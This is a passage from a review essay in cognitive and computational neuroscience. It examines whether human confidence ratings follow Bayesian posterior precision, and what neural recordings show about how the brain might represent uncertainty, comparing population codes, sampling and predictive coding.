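People were more confident when their probability estimates were far from 0.5, where estimates tend to be more precise. But the ideal observer's confidence explained further variation in their ratings (p = 0.006), so the extremeness of their estimates did not fully account for their confidence. Another group reported probabilities only in a practice session and afterwards rated just their confidence. They showed the same pattern, so it did not result from giving an estimate immediately before each rating.

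Meyniel and colleagues then tested a more elaborate shortcut based on how predictable the next stimulus was, how many stimuli had arrived since the last jump, and how much the latest stimulus had changed the estimate. Each factor affected confidence in the expected direction. After the researchers removed these effects, the remaining variation in people's confidence still rose and fell with the ideal observer's confidence (p = 0.01). People were also less confident when it was unclear when the last jump had happened. A learner who simply counts stimuli since a definite jump would ignore this uncertainty.

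These results exclude several simple rules, but only with the inputs as the researchers measured them. They took two of those inputs, the time of the last jump and the latest change in the estimate, from the ideal observer. A person who simply counted from the last jump they had noticed could have a different count, and that mismatch could leave their confidence correlated with the ideal observer's. The excluded rules also do not include one based on a running average of recent surprises, which would rise after a jump and fall as the person relearned. In a related task where people predicted the next outcome, *Consistency within change* (2024) found that people were less confident when a Bayesian learner's uncertainty or estimated probability of a jump was high. But they were also more confident after a successful prediction, even when the analysis accounted for those Bayesian quantities.

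### What a correlation of 0.23 can show

In *Brain dynamics for confidence-weighted learning*, Meyniel (2020) repeated the task with 24 people who listened to two tones. On average, their probability estimates correlated with the Bayesian model's at 0.62, and their confidence correlated with the model's at 0.23. This time Meyniel removed the effects of eleven other quantities, including the person's own estimate, the latest surprise and the number of tones since the last jump. A small relation between people's confidence and the model's remained (p = 0.002).

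Mulders, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence of probabilistic predictions modulates the cortical response to pain*, found similar values in 31 people who felt sequences of cool and painfully hot stimuli on the forearm. The correlations were 0.66 for estimates and 0.29 for confidence. The researchers had fitted the model to the estimates alone, so its agreement with the confidence ratings is more impressive than the size of the correlation suggests.

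Still, a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 38 percent for a correlation of 0.62. The weaker correlation is evidence that people know something about how precise their estimates are, but not that their confidence is the precision of a posterior, because many other quantities would correlate with the ratings at least as well.

A correlation as low as 0.23 does not refute the Bayesian account either, because confidence ratings may contain a lot of noise. If noise made up three-quarters of the variation in someone's ratings, the ratings would correlate with the model at only 0.5 even if the person's underlying confidence were perfectly Bayesian. An experimenter could estimate this ceiling by giving people the same sequence twice and checking how well their ratings agree. A correlation of 0.23 would be a good result if the ceiling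 were 0.3. If the ceiling were 0.8, the model would leave most of the consistent variation in people's ratings unexplained.

### Confidence in an average reward

In *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning*, Boldt, Blundell and De Martino (2019) studied people's confidence in their estimates of rewards. In their first experiment, 21 people watched two slot machines pay out between 0 and 100 points. After most payouts, they marked on a grid what they thought that machine paid on average and how sure they were. Their estimates were off by 11 points on average in the first half of a block of trials and by 8 points in the second half, and their confidence rose over the same period.

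But in 20 of the 21 people, confidence tended to fall after a surprising payout. Boldt and colleagues took this as evidence against a Bayesian account, because a Bayesian learner should become more certain with every new piece of evidence, even a surprising one.

That is true only if the learner already knows how much the payouts vary. Suppose a machine has paid 40, 50, 60 and 50 points, and then pays 90. If the learner knows that payouts have an SD of 20, the SD of the estimated average falls from 10 to 8.9, as it would after any fifth payout. If the learner has to judge the variability from the payouts, the 90 suggests that they vary more than they seemed to, and the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty about an average, rises from 4.1 to 8.6. A learner who thinks the machine may have changed would lose confidence too.

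Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2026), in *Confidence phenotypes*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same ratings. Their Bayesian learner infers the whole distribution of each machine's payouts, including its scatter, so a surprising payout can lower its confidence. They compared it with simpler rules and estimated that it best described about 60 percent of people. Under the best of these rules, confidence grows with the square root of the number of payouts seen.

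They also used data from Quandt and colleagues' *Confidence in Evaluations and Value-Based Decisions Reflects Variation in Experienced Values* (2022). In two experiments with 62 and 60 people, participants saw a rapid series of 100 rewards from one option before each rating. The standard deviation of the rewards ranged from 5 to 40 across options. People were less confident about the average when the rewards varied more, which a rule based only on the number of rewards can't explain. The Bayesian model best described an estimated 94 percent of people in one experiment and 96 percent in the other.

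These results do not clearly separate Bayesian learning from simpler rules. For the average of n outcomes with an SD of σ, one over the SD of the estimate is √n / σ, so precision depends on both the number of outcomes and their scatter. The slot machines in Boldt and colleagues' experiment all had an SD of 19 or 20 points, so their design mainly varied n, and the square-root rule gives nearly the same predictions as the Bayesian learner. In Quandt and colleagues' experiments n was always 100, so people who reported only the scatter of the rewards would also look Bayesian. When Comay and colleagues simulated people who tracked the scatter with a simple delta rule, their comparison misclassified them as Bayesian learners in 81 percent of cases.

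The Bayesian account has the advantage of covering both data sets with one formula, while each of the simple rules fails in one of them. But neither experiment required people to weigh the number of rewards against their scatter over a wide range. A sharper test would compare 25 rewards with an SD of 10 and 100 rewards with an SD of 20. The standard error of the average is 2 in both cases, so a Bayesian learner should be equally confident about both. A person who judged only by number would be more confident about the longer series, and a person who judged only by scatter would be more confident about the shorter one.

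One result from Boldt and colleagues' second experiment, in which 30 people mostly chose for themselves, also fits the formula poorly. People were less confident in a machine's value when its past payouts had varied more, but after accounting for this variation, the researchers found no reliable increase in confidence as a block went on (p = 0.46).

### When people are too confident in a wrong choice

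Comay and colleagues next examined decision confidence in 89 people who chose repeatedly between two options and rated how sure they were that they had picked the better one. Thirty were the participants in Boldt and colleagues' second experiment. The other 59 took part in two new studies, the second a preregistered repeat of the first.

The probability of being correct, calculated from the two posteriors, predicted average confidence well when people had chosen the better option (r = 0.87) and less well when they had chosen the worse one (r = 0.74). A Bayesian learner's confidence in wrong choices should fall as it gathers evidence, following the folded-X pattern, but people remained more confident in their wrong choices than the model predicted.

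The researchers therefore tried a mixture:

confidence = ω × P(correct) + (1 − ω) × overall value confidence,

where overall value confidence is high when the two posteriors are narrow, whichever option is better. The mixture raised the correlations to 0.93 for correct choices and 0.90 for errors, and it was the preferred model for 65 of the 89 people. In Boldt and colleagues' data alone, the two models tied.

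Adding overall certainty makes the model's confidence less sensible. Imagine one pair of options with estimated values of −10 and 10, each with an SD of 3, and another pair that both have an estimated value of 0 with an SD of 0.4. The first choice is easy and the second is a coin toss. A person who relied on overall certainty would nevertheless be more confident about the coin toss. Comay and colleagues found that people gave most weight to the probability of being correct, with an average ω of 0.95, which prevents such absurd results. (The two ingredients are on different scales, so this doesn't mean that 95 percent of confidence comes from the probability. But the probability also had the larger effect when the researchers put both on a common scale.)

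The mixture isn't simple overfitting, because the comparison penalized its extra parameter and distinguished the two models almost perfectly in simulated data. The misfit on errors is also real. It is much less certain what the second ingredient represents in people.

The journal eLife called *Confidence phenotypes* valuable and its evidence solid, but asked for more clarity about how the two kinds of confidence interact and whether the data can distinguish the models. One reviewer pointed out that overall certainty grows over a block of trials. Anything else that grows with time, such as familiarity with the task, could so improve the fit in the same way. An experimenter could separate time from certainty by varying the scatter of the outcomes. Four outcomes with an SD of 10 and 25 outcomes with an SD of 25 leave the learner equally uncertain, with an SD of 5 in each case, but the second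 series takes much longer.

Comay and colleagues also tested a model that ignores uncertainty and calculates confidence from the difference between the two estimated values plus the value of the chosen option. The mixture did only slightly better than this model in the three main data sets, so the count of 65 out of 89 shows only that the mixture beats the pure Bayesian model. The researchers then tested 15 more people with rewards that varied in both average and scatter, and the mixture did clearly better. This is the best evidence that uncertainty affects confidence, though it comes from a small group.

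Another possible explanation for the errors is that people learn imprecisely. The model assumes that everyone calculates the posterior means exactly but sometimes chooses the option with the lower mean. Studies of noisy learning suggest instead that people often choose the option that is better by their own slightly wrong estimates. Suppose the exact posterior means are 55 for A and 47 for B, and the SD of the difference is 5. Under the model, someone who chooses B has a 5 percent chance of being right. A person who had misjudged the averages as 50 for A and 52 for B would choose B with 66 percent confidence, and would be applying the Bayesian formula correctly. Wrong choices are the most likely to come from such mistakes, so imprecise learning would raise confidence mainly on errors, where the pure Bayesian model fails.

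Boldt and colleagues' data could be used to check this. People also rated each machine's value and their certainty about it, so a researcher could calculate the probability of being correct from those ratings instead of from an ideal learner's posteriors. Boldt and colleagues found that people were more confident in a choice when they were surer of either machine's value. That alone doesn't favour the mixture, because narrower posteriors also raise the Bayesian probability of being correct when the person has chosen the machine that seemed better. The mixture predicts that certainty about the values should still raise confidence after controlling for that probability.

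Comay and colleagues go further and describe people's different weights as "phenotypes". People whose ratings depended more on the probability of being correct also chose better and distinguished their right choices from their wrong ones more accurately. The reviewers objected that the weights vary continuously rather than forming separate types, and that the researchers derived the weights from the same behaviour the weights were meant to explain. Someone who pays little attention will choose worse and give less orderly ratings, so worse choices would accompany less orderly ratings whatever the source of confidence. *Meta-cognitive Efficiency in Learned Value-based Choice* explains that comparing how well people recognize their own errors is also harder in learning tasks, because the choices change in difficulty as people learn.

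### More confidence when there is something to win

Rewards affect confidence even when they don't affect whether a choice is correct. Suppose that in one pair of options, A has a 75 percent chance of winning £1 and B has a 25 percent chance. In another pair, C has a 25 percent chance of losing £1 and D has a 75 percent chance. A is better than B by 50 pence on average, and C is better than D by the same amount. After equal experience with both pairs, a Bayesian learner should be equally confident in choosing A and C. But people tend to be more confident when seeking gains than when avoiding losses, a bias that Maël Lebreton and his collaborators described in 2018.

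According to Comay and colleagues, models can reproduce this bias by giving the learned value of the chosen option too much weight in confidence. In the example, A is worth 75 pence on average and C is worth −25 pence, so a person whose confidence partly reflects that value will feel surer of A. This resembles the positive evidence bias in perception, where evidence for the chosen answer counts more than evidence against it.

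Comay and colleagues' Bayesian model doesn't produce the bias, and they suggest extending it to depend in some way on the context in which rewards occur. For example, one could assume that people treat good results as a sign that they are choosing well, which may often be true in everyday life. This assumption would need independent support.

### How confidence affects learning and exploration

Confidence helps a learner judge how much a new observation should count. With the flat prior used earlier, someone who has seen 5 A's out of 10 stimuli will raise the estimated probability of A from 0.50 to 0.54 after another A, while someone who has seen 20 out of 40 will raise it only to 0.51. The more confident learner adjusts less, just as the Kalman filter's learning rate falls when its estimate has a smaller variance.

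Meyniel looked for this effect in the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Between 155 and 230 milliseconds after a tone, the response was stronger when the tone was surprising and weaker when the model's confidence in its prediction was higher. Mulders and colleagues also found weaker electrical responses to heat and cold when their model's confidence was higher. However, they found no significant effect of the model's prediction error, so their result is weaker evidence that confidence reduces the effect of a surprise. Both studies used the model's confidence on each trial because people rated their own only occasionally. Neither study shows that a weaker response led to a smaller change in what the person believed.

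Uncertainty can also be a reason to explore, which means trying an option that currently looks worse in order to learn more about it. On 22 percent of trials in Boldt and colleagues' second experiment, people chose the machine they had rated lower. They did so more often when they were unsure about the machine they had rated higher.

Some of this may not have been exploration. The researchers took each person's preferences from their latest ratings, which could be several trials old. Someone who is unsure of a machine's value will revise their estimate more readily, and if they then choose the machine that now seems better, the analysis would count that choice as exploration. *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know* reports that, in a task with no slot machines to explore, people's choices between items agreed less with their earlier ratings when they had been less confident in those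 ratings. Asking for new ratings immediately before each choice would separate exploration from a change of mind.

Comay and colleagues tested the same idea with a common rule for choices, in which the probability of choosing the option that looks better is

1 / (1 + e^(−slope × difference in value)).

When two options differ by 8 points, a slope of 0.1 gives a 69 percent chance of choosing the higher-valued one, and a slope of 0.2 gives 83 percent. In all three data sets, a model whose slope increases with overall value confidence described people's choices better than one with a constant slope. People therefore chose more consistently as they learned, as expected if certainty reduces exploration. But the same concern about time applies here, since practice alone could make choices more consistent toward the end of a block.

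Exploration also makes it less obvious what a confidence rating means. A person who tries the worse-looking machine may be confident that this will increase their total reward but not their reward on the next trial. In *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice*, Solopchuk and Dayan (2025) asked 250 people to rate their confidence about immediate and total reward separately. They expected people to be more confident about total reward than immediate reward after exploratory choices. They did not find this difference, although people explored more when they had more trials left. Either people do not separate the two goals when they judge their confidence, or they do not explore for the reason the researchers assumed.

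### Learning a prior without feedback

Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022), in *The value of confidence*, argue that when no outcome is shown, people use confidence in place of feedback, learning values from the difference between the confidence they expected and the confidence they feel. Zylberberg, Wolpert and Shadlen (2018), in *Counterfactual Reasoning Underlies the Learning of Priors in Decision Making*, examined how people could use confidence to learn a prior without feedback. They give the example of someone sorting tomatoes into ripe and unripe. Knowing how many tomatoes in a crate are ripe would help, but the sorter can learn this only from their own uncertain judgements.

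In the experiment, three people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, in 485 blocks of 15 to 42 trials. Within a block, the proportion of rightward trials, B, was 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent. They knew that these six values were equally likely but not which one applied, and they received no feedback until the end of the block. After each trial, they reported the direction and their confidence in it, then whether the block had more leftward or rightward trials and their confidence in that.

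A Bayesian learner updates the probability of each possible value of B by the rule

new probability of B ∝ old probability of B × [B × q + (1 − B) × (1 − q)],

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and q is the probability that the dots moved right, judged from the dots alone. Zylberberg and colleagues call q *counterfactual confidence*, because it is the confidence the person would have if both directions were equally common.

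Suppose that q is 0.7 on the first trial. The probability that the block favours right then rises from 50 to 62 percent, and the expected proportion of rightward trials rises to 59 percent. On the next trial the dots move at random, so q is 0.5 and the Bayesian learner's belief about the block should not change. But the learner's confidence that these dots moved right is 59 percent, because it includes the prior. Someone who used that number in place of q would raise the probability that the block favours right to 67 percent without any new evidence, and would keep raising it on further trials like this one.

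People learned the priors. They increasingly chose the more common direction, became more accurate, and were more confident when the prior was strong and agreed with their choice. So their confidence took the prior into account, unlike in the experiment where a cued prior favoured neither answer. The researchers compared the Bayesian learner with two models that had the same number of parameters, one that only counts its own left and right choices and one that uses its actual confidence. The Bayesian learner's log-likelihood, summed over the three people, was higher than theirs by 70 and 75, and it fitted each person best.

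The model then predicted people's reports about which way the block leaned, which the researchers had not used to fit it. But the other two models made similar predictions, and the Bayesian model was only somewhat more accurate. On trials with completely random motion, people shifted their reports further toward the direction they already favoured. The Bayesian model does not allow this shift, but a learner who uses actual confidence would make it. Zylberberg and colleagues explained the shift by adding a parameter to the model so that people express each change of belief gradually, over several trials. This parameter also accounts for the slow start of people's reports.

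People could leave the prior out when they update it without imagining a world in which both directions are equally common. The evidence from the dots is available before it is combined with the prior, so a learner could adjust their expectations by an amount that depends directly on the strength of that evidence, as in the evidence-strength models of confidence. This would avoid counting the prior twice without calculating q. The comparison didn't include such a learner. An experimenter could test for one by varying the noise between trials, so that equally strong evidence implies different probabilities, and checking whether the strength or the probability determines how fast people learn the prior.

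## Looking for probabilities in neural activity

Different algorithms can produce the same choices, confidence ratings and response times. In 2016, for example, a model that draws samples from a posterior turned out to give too much weight to evidence from early in a trial. Haefner and colleagues describe a follow-up study in which a model without sampling predicted the same bias, so the bias alone can't show that the brain is sampling. They also point out that a flexible enough neural network will learn to give roughly Bayesian answers if it trains on problems where such answers work best. The network need not contain anything that corresponds to a prior or a likelihood.

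Recordings of neural activity can narrow the possibilities if they show that a signal varies with the observer's uncertainty from trial to trial while the stimulus stays the same, and that the observer's later decisions depend on that signal. The stimulus needs to stay the same because changing the contrast of a pattern, for example, changes neural activity, uncertainty and accuracy together, so a supposed uncertainty signal may only be a contrast signal. The volatility signal in the anterior cingulate cortex has a similar problem, because it depended on the outcomes people saw.

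### Population codes

In 2006, Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget proposed that the ordinary variability of neurons makes some Bayesian calculations easy. Their proposal is called a *probabilistic population code*. Let fᵢ(s) be the average number of spikes that neuron i fires in response to a stimulus s, and let rᵢ be the number it fires on one trial. Suppose that the counts are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The log-likelihood of s is then

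Σ rᵢ ln fᵢ(s) − Σ fᵢ(s) + a constant.

If the neurons' preferred stimuli cover the whole range evenly, the second sum is nearly the same for every s and can be dropped, leaving a weighted sum of spike counts.

Now suppose that one group of neurons responds to sight and another to touch, with the same preferences and independent noise. Multiplying their likelihoods means adding the logarithms, which gives

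Σ (rᵢ + tᵢ) ln fᵢ(s) + a constant,

where tᵢ is the count from the matching touch neuron. A third group can therefore represent the combined likelihood if its neurons simply add the spikes they receive from the other two.

If each neuron's average response is a bell curve with an SD of 20°, the likelihood is also a bell curve, with an SD of 20° divided by the square root of the total number of spikes. With 64 spikes from sight and 16 from touch, the SDs are 2.5° and 5°. The 80 spikes together give an SD of 2.24°, which matches the averaging formula, and sight gets 80 percent of the weight without any neuron having to calculate a variance.

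Other calculations are harder with this code. For instance, to judge an object's shape regardless of its distance, an observer has to add up probabilities over all possible distances. That requires neurons to multiply their inputs and divide by the overall activity, although Haefner and colleagues consider both operations biologically plausible.

### Sampling

According to the sampling account, the activity of a group of neurons at any moment represents one possible interpretation of the scene. The activity keeps changing, and over time each interpretation occurs in proportion to its posterior probability. Other brain areas could then estimate any quantity by averaging over time.

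*Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) developed this idea for the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process most visual input. In its model, an image is a sum of small striped features multiplied by an overall contrast, plus noise. The voltage across a neuron's membrane represents how strongly one feature is present. A faint image provides little information about the features, so the posterior is broad and the voltages should fluctuate more widely than they would for a clear image.

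Sampling takes time. Orbán and colleagues treat voltages about 20 milliseconds apart as independent samples, so a fifth of a second yields only ten samples. If the posterior is Gaussian, a standard deviation estimated from ten samples will typically be off by about 24 percent.

### Variational and predictive-coding schemes

A variational scheme replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution, such as a Gaussian, and adjusts that distribution's parameters to match the posterior as closely as possible. Neural activity represents those parameters.

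*Predictive coding* is the best-known version. Some neurons represent the current estimate, and others represent errors, the gaps between that estimate and what the senses or prior expectations indicate. In the Gaussian case, the estimate changes at a rate proportional to

(x − estimate) / σₓ² − (estimate − μ) / σₚ².

If the measurement is 10 with an SD of 1, and the prior has a mean of 0 and an SD of 2, the estimate rises from 0 and stops at 8, where both terms equal 2. This is the precision-weighted average again, reached by gradually reducing errors.

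The simplification makes predictive coding less accurate when the unknowns are correlated, because the usual version treats them as independent. An object that casts a given image may be small and near or large and far, so its size and distance are correlated in the posterior. Suppose that each has an SD of 1 and the correlation is 0.9. If the standard variational method ignores the correlation, it gives an SD of only 0.44 for each, and an observer who used it would be far too sure of both. Haefner and colleagues therefore consider predictive coding much more limited than population codes or sampling.

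### What the variability of neurons can show

The proposals disagree about why a neuron responds differently each time the same stimulus appears:

| Proposal | What represents uncertainty | Role of trial-to-trial variability |
|---|---|---|
| Population code | The level and pattern of spiking | Noise, with a variance that typically grows in proportion to the mean |
| Sampling | The spread of activity over time | Part of the code, and larger when uncertainty is greater |
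| Variational or predictive coding | Parameters of the simplified posterior | Noise, with no necessary link to uncertainty |

The evidence here comes from animals. In recordings from anaesthetized cats and awake monkeys, Orbán and colleagues found that variability in V1 fell when a stimulus appeared and fell further at higher contrast. In the cats, changing a pattern's orientation altered the average response much more than the variability of the voltage. The model predicted these results with most of its parameters taken from natural image statistics and only three tuned to neural data. However, variability falls in many parts of the cortex when a stimulus appears, so the drop may have causes unrelated to inference. *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics* (Festa, Aschner and colleagues, 2021) provides more specific support, linking variability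 in monkey V1 to inference adapted to natural images.

*Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* makes the related proposal that neurons' average response represents a visual feature, while fluctuations in how strongly they respond overall represent the uncertainty about it. The proposal is based on recordings from two visual areas in monkeys.

The variance of a cortical neuron's spike count is roughly equal to its mean. Researchers often cite this as further evidence for population codes, but sampling can also produce it. For example, if each brief time bin is a sample of whether some feature is present, and contains a spike with probability 0.05, the variance is 0.95 times the mean.

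As contrast rises, V1 neurons respond more strongly, but the range of orientations they respond to stays about the same, which seemed to refute sampling. If a neuron's activity were proportional to the probability of its preferred orientation, that range should shrink as the orientation becomes clearer. Orbán and colleagues' model avoids the problem because its neurons represent the strength of small features, not the orientation of the whole pattern. Haefner and colleagues add that a sampling code for such features can look exactly like a population code to an experimenter who assumes that the neurons represent orientation. This defence of sampling is reasonable, but it shows that neural models, like Bayesian models of behaviour, are flexible. When a prediction fails, a researcher can keep the code and change what the neurons are supposed to represent.

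Some tests do not require knowing what the neurons represent. If an observer's prior is accurate, its posteriors must average out to the prior. For example, an observer who knows that 80 percent of patterns tilt right should give "right" an average probability of 80 percent. In complete darkness there is no visual evidence, so the posterior equals the prior. If neurons sample from the posterior, their activity in the dark should have the same distribution as their activity averaged over natural scenes. Pietro Berkes and his collaborators confirmed this in the V1 of adult ferrets in 2011. Haefner and colleagues regard it as perhaps the only finding they reviewed that clearly favours one code, in this case sampling, because the result is harder to explain under the other codes.

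### Decoding uncertainty from the human visual cortex

In 2015, Ruben van Bergen, Janneke Jehee and two collaborators looked for uncertainty that varied even when the stimulus did not. They scanned 18 people using functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. On each trial, participants saw a striped pattern at a random orientation for 1.5 seconds, then turned a bar to match it. The researchers estimated how the signal at each point in the early visual cortex depended on orientation, and how noise was shared between points. They then applied Bayes' rule with a flat prior to each trial's activity to get a probability distribution over orientations, and used its width as the decoded uncertainty.

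The distributions were wider for slanted patterns than for nearly vertical or horizontal ones, and people also reported slanted patterns less precisely. When the researchers removed the effect of orientation, people's reports still varied more on trials with wider distributions. The contrast never changed, so neither contrast nor orientation can explain this. Scanner noise can't explain it either, because it would widen the distributions without affecting people's reports.

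Later human studies extended the method. *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity* used contrasts of 1, 5 and 10 percent and found more decoded uncertainty at lower contrast. *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution* tested a prediction about the shape of the distribution. A moving dot leaves a streak that shows the line of motion but not the direction along it. An observer who uses both the streak and the motion should therefore have a posterior with two peaks, at the true direction and its opposite. The decoded distributions had this shape, which a method that produced only an estimate and a margin of error would have missed.

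But fMRI pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point and responds slowly to changes in it. So these results can show that the human visual cortex contains information about uncertainty, but they can hardly show whether neurons carry it by sampling or in some other way.

### Does the brain use what experimenters decode?

Sceptics can object that decoding uncertainty from neural activity does not show that the brain represents it, because the experimenter's program might be the only thing that computes the distribution. Anyone who knows how a noisy signal depends on the stimulus can apply Bayes' rule to the signal and obtain a posterior. Haefner and colleagues note that this is possible even with retinal activity, and that such activity should not count as a representation of probability unless the brain uses it as one.

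The link between decoded uncertainty and the precision of people's reports doesn't answer this objection, because a noisier signal makes reports more variable even if the observer has no idea how noisy it is. Van Bergen and his collaborators also found that people's reports were more biased away from vertical and horizontal when decoded uncertainty was high, and took this as a sign that people use their uncertainty. This is suggestive, but noise can increase bias even when the observer knows nothing about the noise. For example, someone who estimates the square of a quantity by squaring an unbiased but noisy measurement will overestimate it, on average, by the variance of the noise, so their bias will be larger when the noise is greater.

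A better test is whether uncertainty changes the weight people give to another source of information. People's reports of orientation tend to shift toward the orientation they saw on the previous trial. A Bayesian observer would rely on the previous trial more when the current signal was uncertain, whereas someone who always gave the previous trial the same weight would show the same average shift however noisy the current signal was. Van Bergen and Jehee (2019), in *Probabilistic representation in human visual cortex reflects uncertainty in serial decisions*, decoded uncertainty from fMRI and found that people's shifts were consistent with giving less weight to uncertain signals. This is the best human evidence that people use the uncertainty researchers decode.

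### Uncertainty and choice in monkeys

In 2020, Edgar Walker, James Cotton, Wei Ji Ma and Andreas Tolias ran a more direct test in two monkeys with 96-electrode arrays in V1. The monkeys sorted striped patterns into two categories centred on the same orientation, a narrow one with an SD of 3° and a wide one with an SD of 15°. As in Adler and Ma's similar task for people, the ideal boundary between the categories moves outward as the noise in the measured orientation grows. It lies 8.9° from the centre if the noise has an SD of 5° and 13.4° if the SD is 10°, so a measurement 10° from the centre should lead to the answer "wide" with the lower noise and "narrow" with the higher.

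The researchers trained a neural network to turn the V1 activity on each trial into a likelihood function. They then compared a model of the monkeys' choices that used the whole function, including its width, with one that used only the function's location and kept the width the same on every trial. The model with the whole function predicted both monkeys' choices better, even when the researchers compared the models separately at each level of contrast. The advantage disappeared when they swapped the shapes of the functions between trials with similar orientations.

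These results rule out several other explanations. The monkeys did not treat every signal as equally reliable, and they did not just use contrast as a stand-in for reliability. The orientation of the pattern also cannot explain the link between the width of the likelihood and the choice. The model took the location of the likelihood into account as well, so the result is not just that noisier signals cause more mistakes.

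Something else, such as attention, may still have affected both V1 and the choice. A monkey whose attention lapsed might have weaker V1 activity and also guess more often. Guessing could mimic part of the Bayesian effect by raising the proportion of "narrow" answers to a measurement at 10° from nearly zero toward one half. However, guessing could not raise the proportion above one half, whereas real uncertainty should if the noise has an SD of 10°. Researchers could look for that difference, or change V1 activity directly and see whether the choices change accordingly.

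The study also doesn't show that monkeys apply Bayes' rule. A rule that moves the boundary outward linearly with uncertainty would use the same signal, and such a rule described Adler and Ma's human participants better than the Bayesian model did. Haefner and colleagues say that links between decoded uncertainty and choice support the view that the brain represents posteriors, but can't identify which code it uses, because every code predicts such links. Koblinger reports preliminary evidence from mice that may help identify the code. Uncertainty in the mice's V1 seemed to lie in how activity changed over time within a trial, as sampling would suggest, and not in its pattern across neurons.

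### Likelihood or posterior in the early visual cortex

Researchers also disagree about whether early visual areas represent the likelihood or the posterior. Under the *likelihood coding* hypothesis, which usually accompanies population codes, V1 represents only the current sensory evidence, and later areas add the prior. Under the *posterior coding* hypothesis, usually paired with sampling, V1 activity already combines the two because higher areas send it signals carrying prior expectations.

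The studies by van Bergen, Walker and their collaborators can't show whether neural activity encodes likelihoods or posteriors, because neither compared different priors. *An information-theoretic framework for optimizing experimental design to distinguish probabilistic neural codes* (Kuo and Walker, 2026) uses V1 recordings from 169 sessions in mice to illustrate the problem. The mice saw all orientations equally often, so the prior was flat, and a program that decoded likelihoods did as well as one that decoded posteriors (p = 0.63), as both hypotheses predict in that case.

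Kuo and Walker propose training animals in two contexts, each with its own prior, and telling them which one applies. Suppose the orientations average −15° in one context and +15° in the other, with an SD of 20° in both, and the sensory noise also has an SD of 20°. After a measurement of 0°, the posterior should be centred on −7.5° in the first context and +7.5° in the second. If V1 represents the likelihood, its activity will be the same in both contexts. Decoding the posterior from that activity alone can then only produce a blend of the two, but a program that decodes the likelihood can combine it with the prior for each context to get the correct posterior.

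The reverse happens if V1 represents the posterior. A measurement of +15° in the first context and a measurement of −15° in the second both give a posterior centred on 0°, and therefore the same activity. The program that reads likelihoods then fails, because that activity could have come from either measurement.

The difference between the two programs' scores indicates whether V1 represents the likelihood or the posterior. Kuo and Walker derived a formula for the expected difference, which they call the *information gap*, and checked it on simulated neurons. The test works poorly if the two priors are too similar, because the context then hardly matters, or too far apart, because the same orientation then seldom appears in both contexts. For low-contrast patterns, they recommend priors with means about 30° apart and an SD of about 20°. Priors with heavy tails work badly because different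 measurements almost never lead to the same posterior. Even with good priors, the gap can be a tenth as large if V1 represents the posterior as it would be if V1 represented the likelihood, so an experiment with too little data could easily miss posterior coding.

Nobody has yet run such an experiment, and it would face problems that the simulations leave out. Animals may not learn the priors accurately, although Kuo and Walker suggest estimating each animal's prior from its choices. Adaptation seems to me more serious. Visual neurons respond less to orientations that have appeared often, so if a context lasts for a whole session, V1 activity could differ between contexts without representing any expectation. Switching the context at random from trial to trial, with a cue each time, would give both contexts the same recent history of stimuli.

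There is already some evidence from mice that priors reach early visual areas. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), mice reported whether a pattern was on the left or the right, while the probability of each side switched between 20 and 80 percent. The mice learned these probabilities and used them to choose more accurately. The researchers found signs of the learned prior in at least 20 to 30 percent of brain regions, including V1 and the area that relays signals from the eye to the cortex. This counts against the idea that only decision-making areas handle the prior, but V1 could carry a signal about the expected side without combining it with the visual evidence.

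In the example with two contexts, posterior coding predicts that the distribution decoded from V1 for the same measurement will shift by 15° between contexts when the noise has an SD of 20°, but by only 6° when clearer patterns reduce the noise to 10°.
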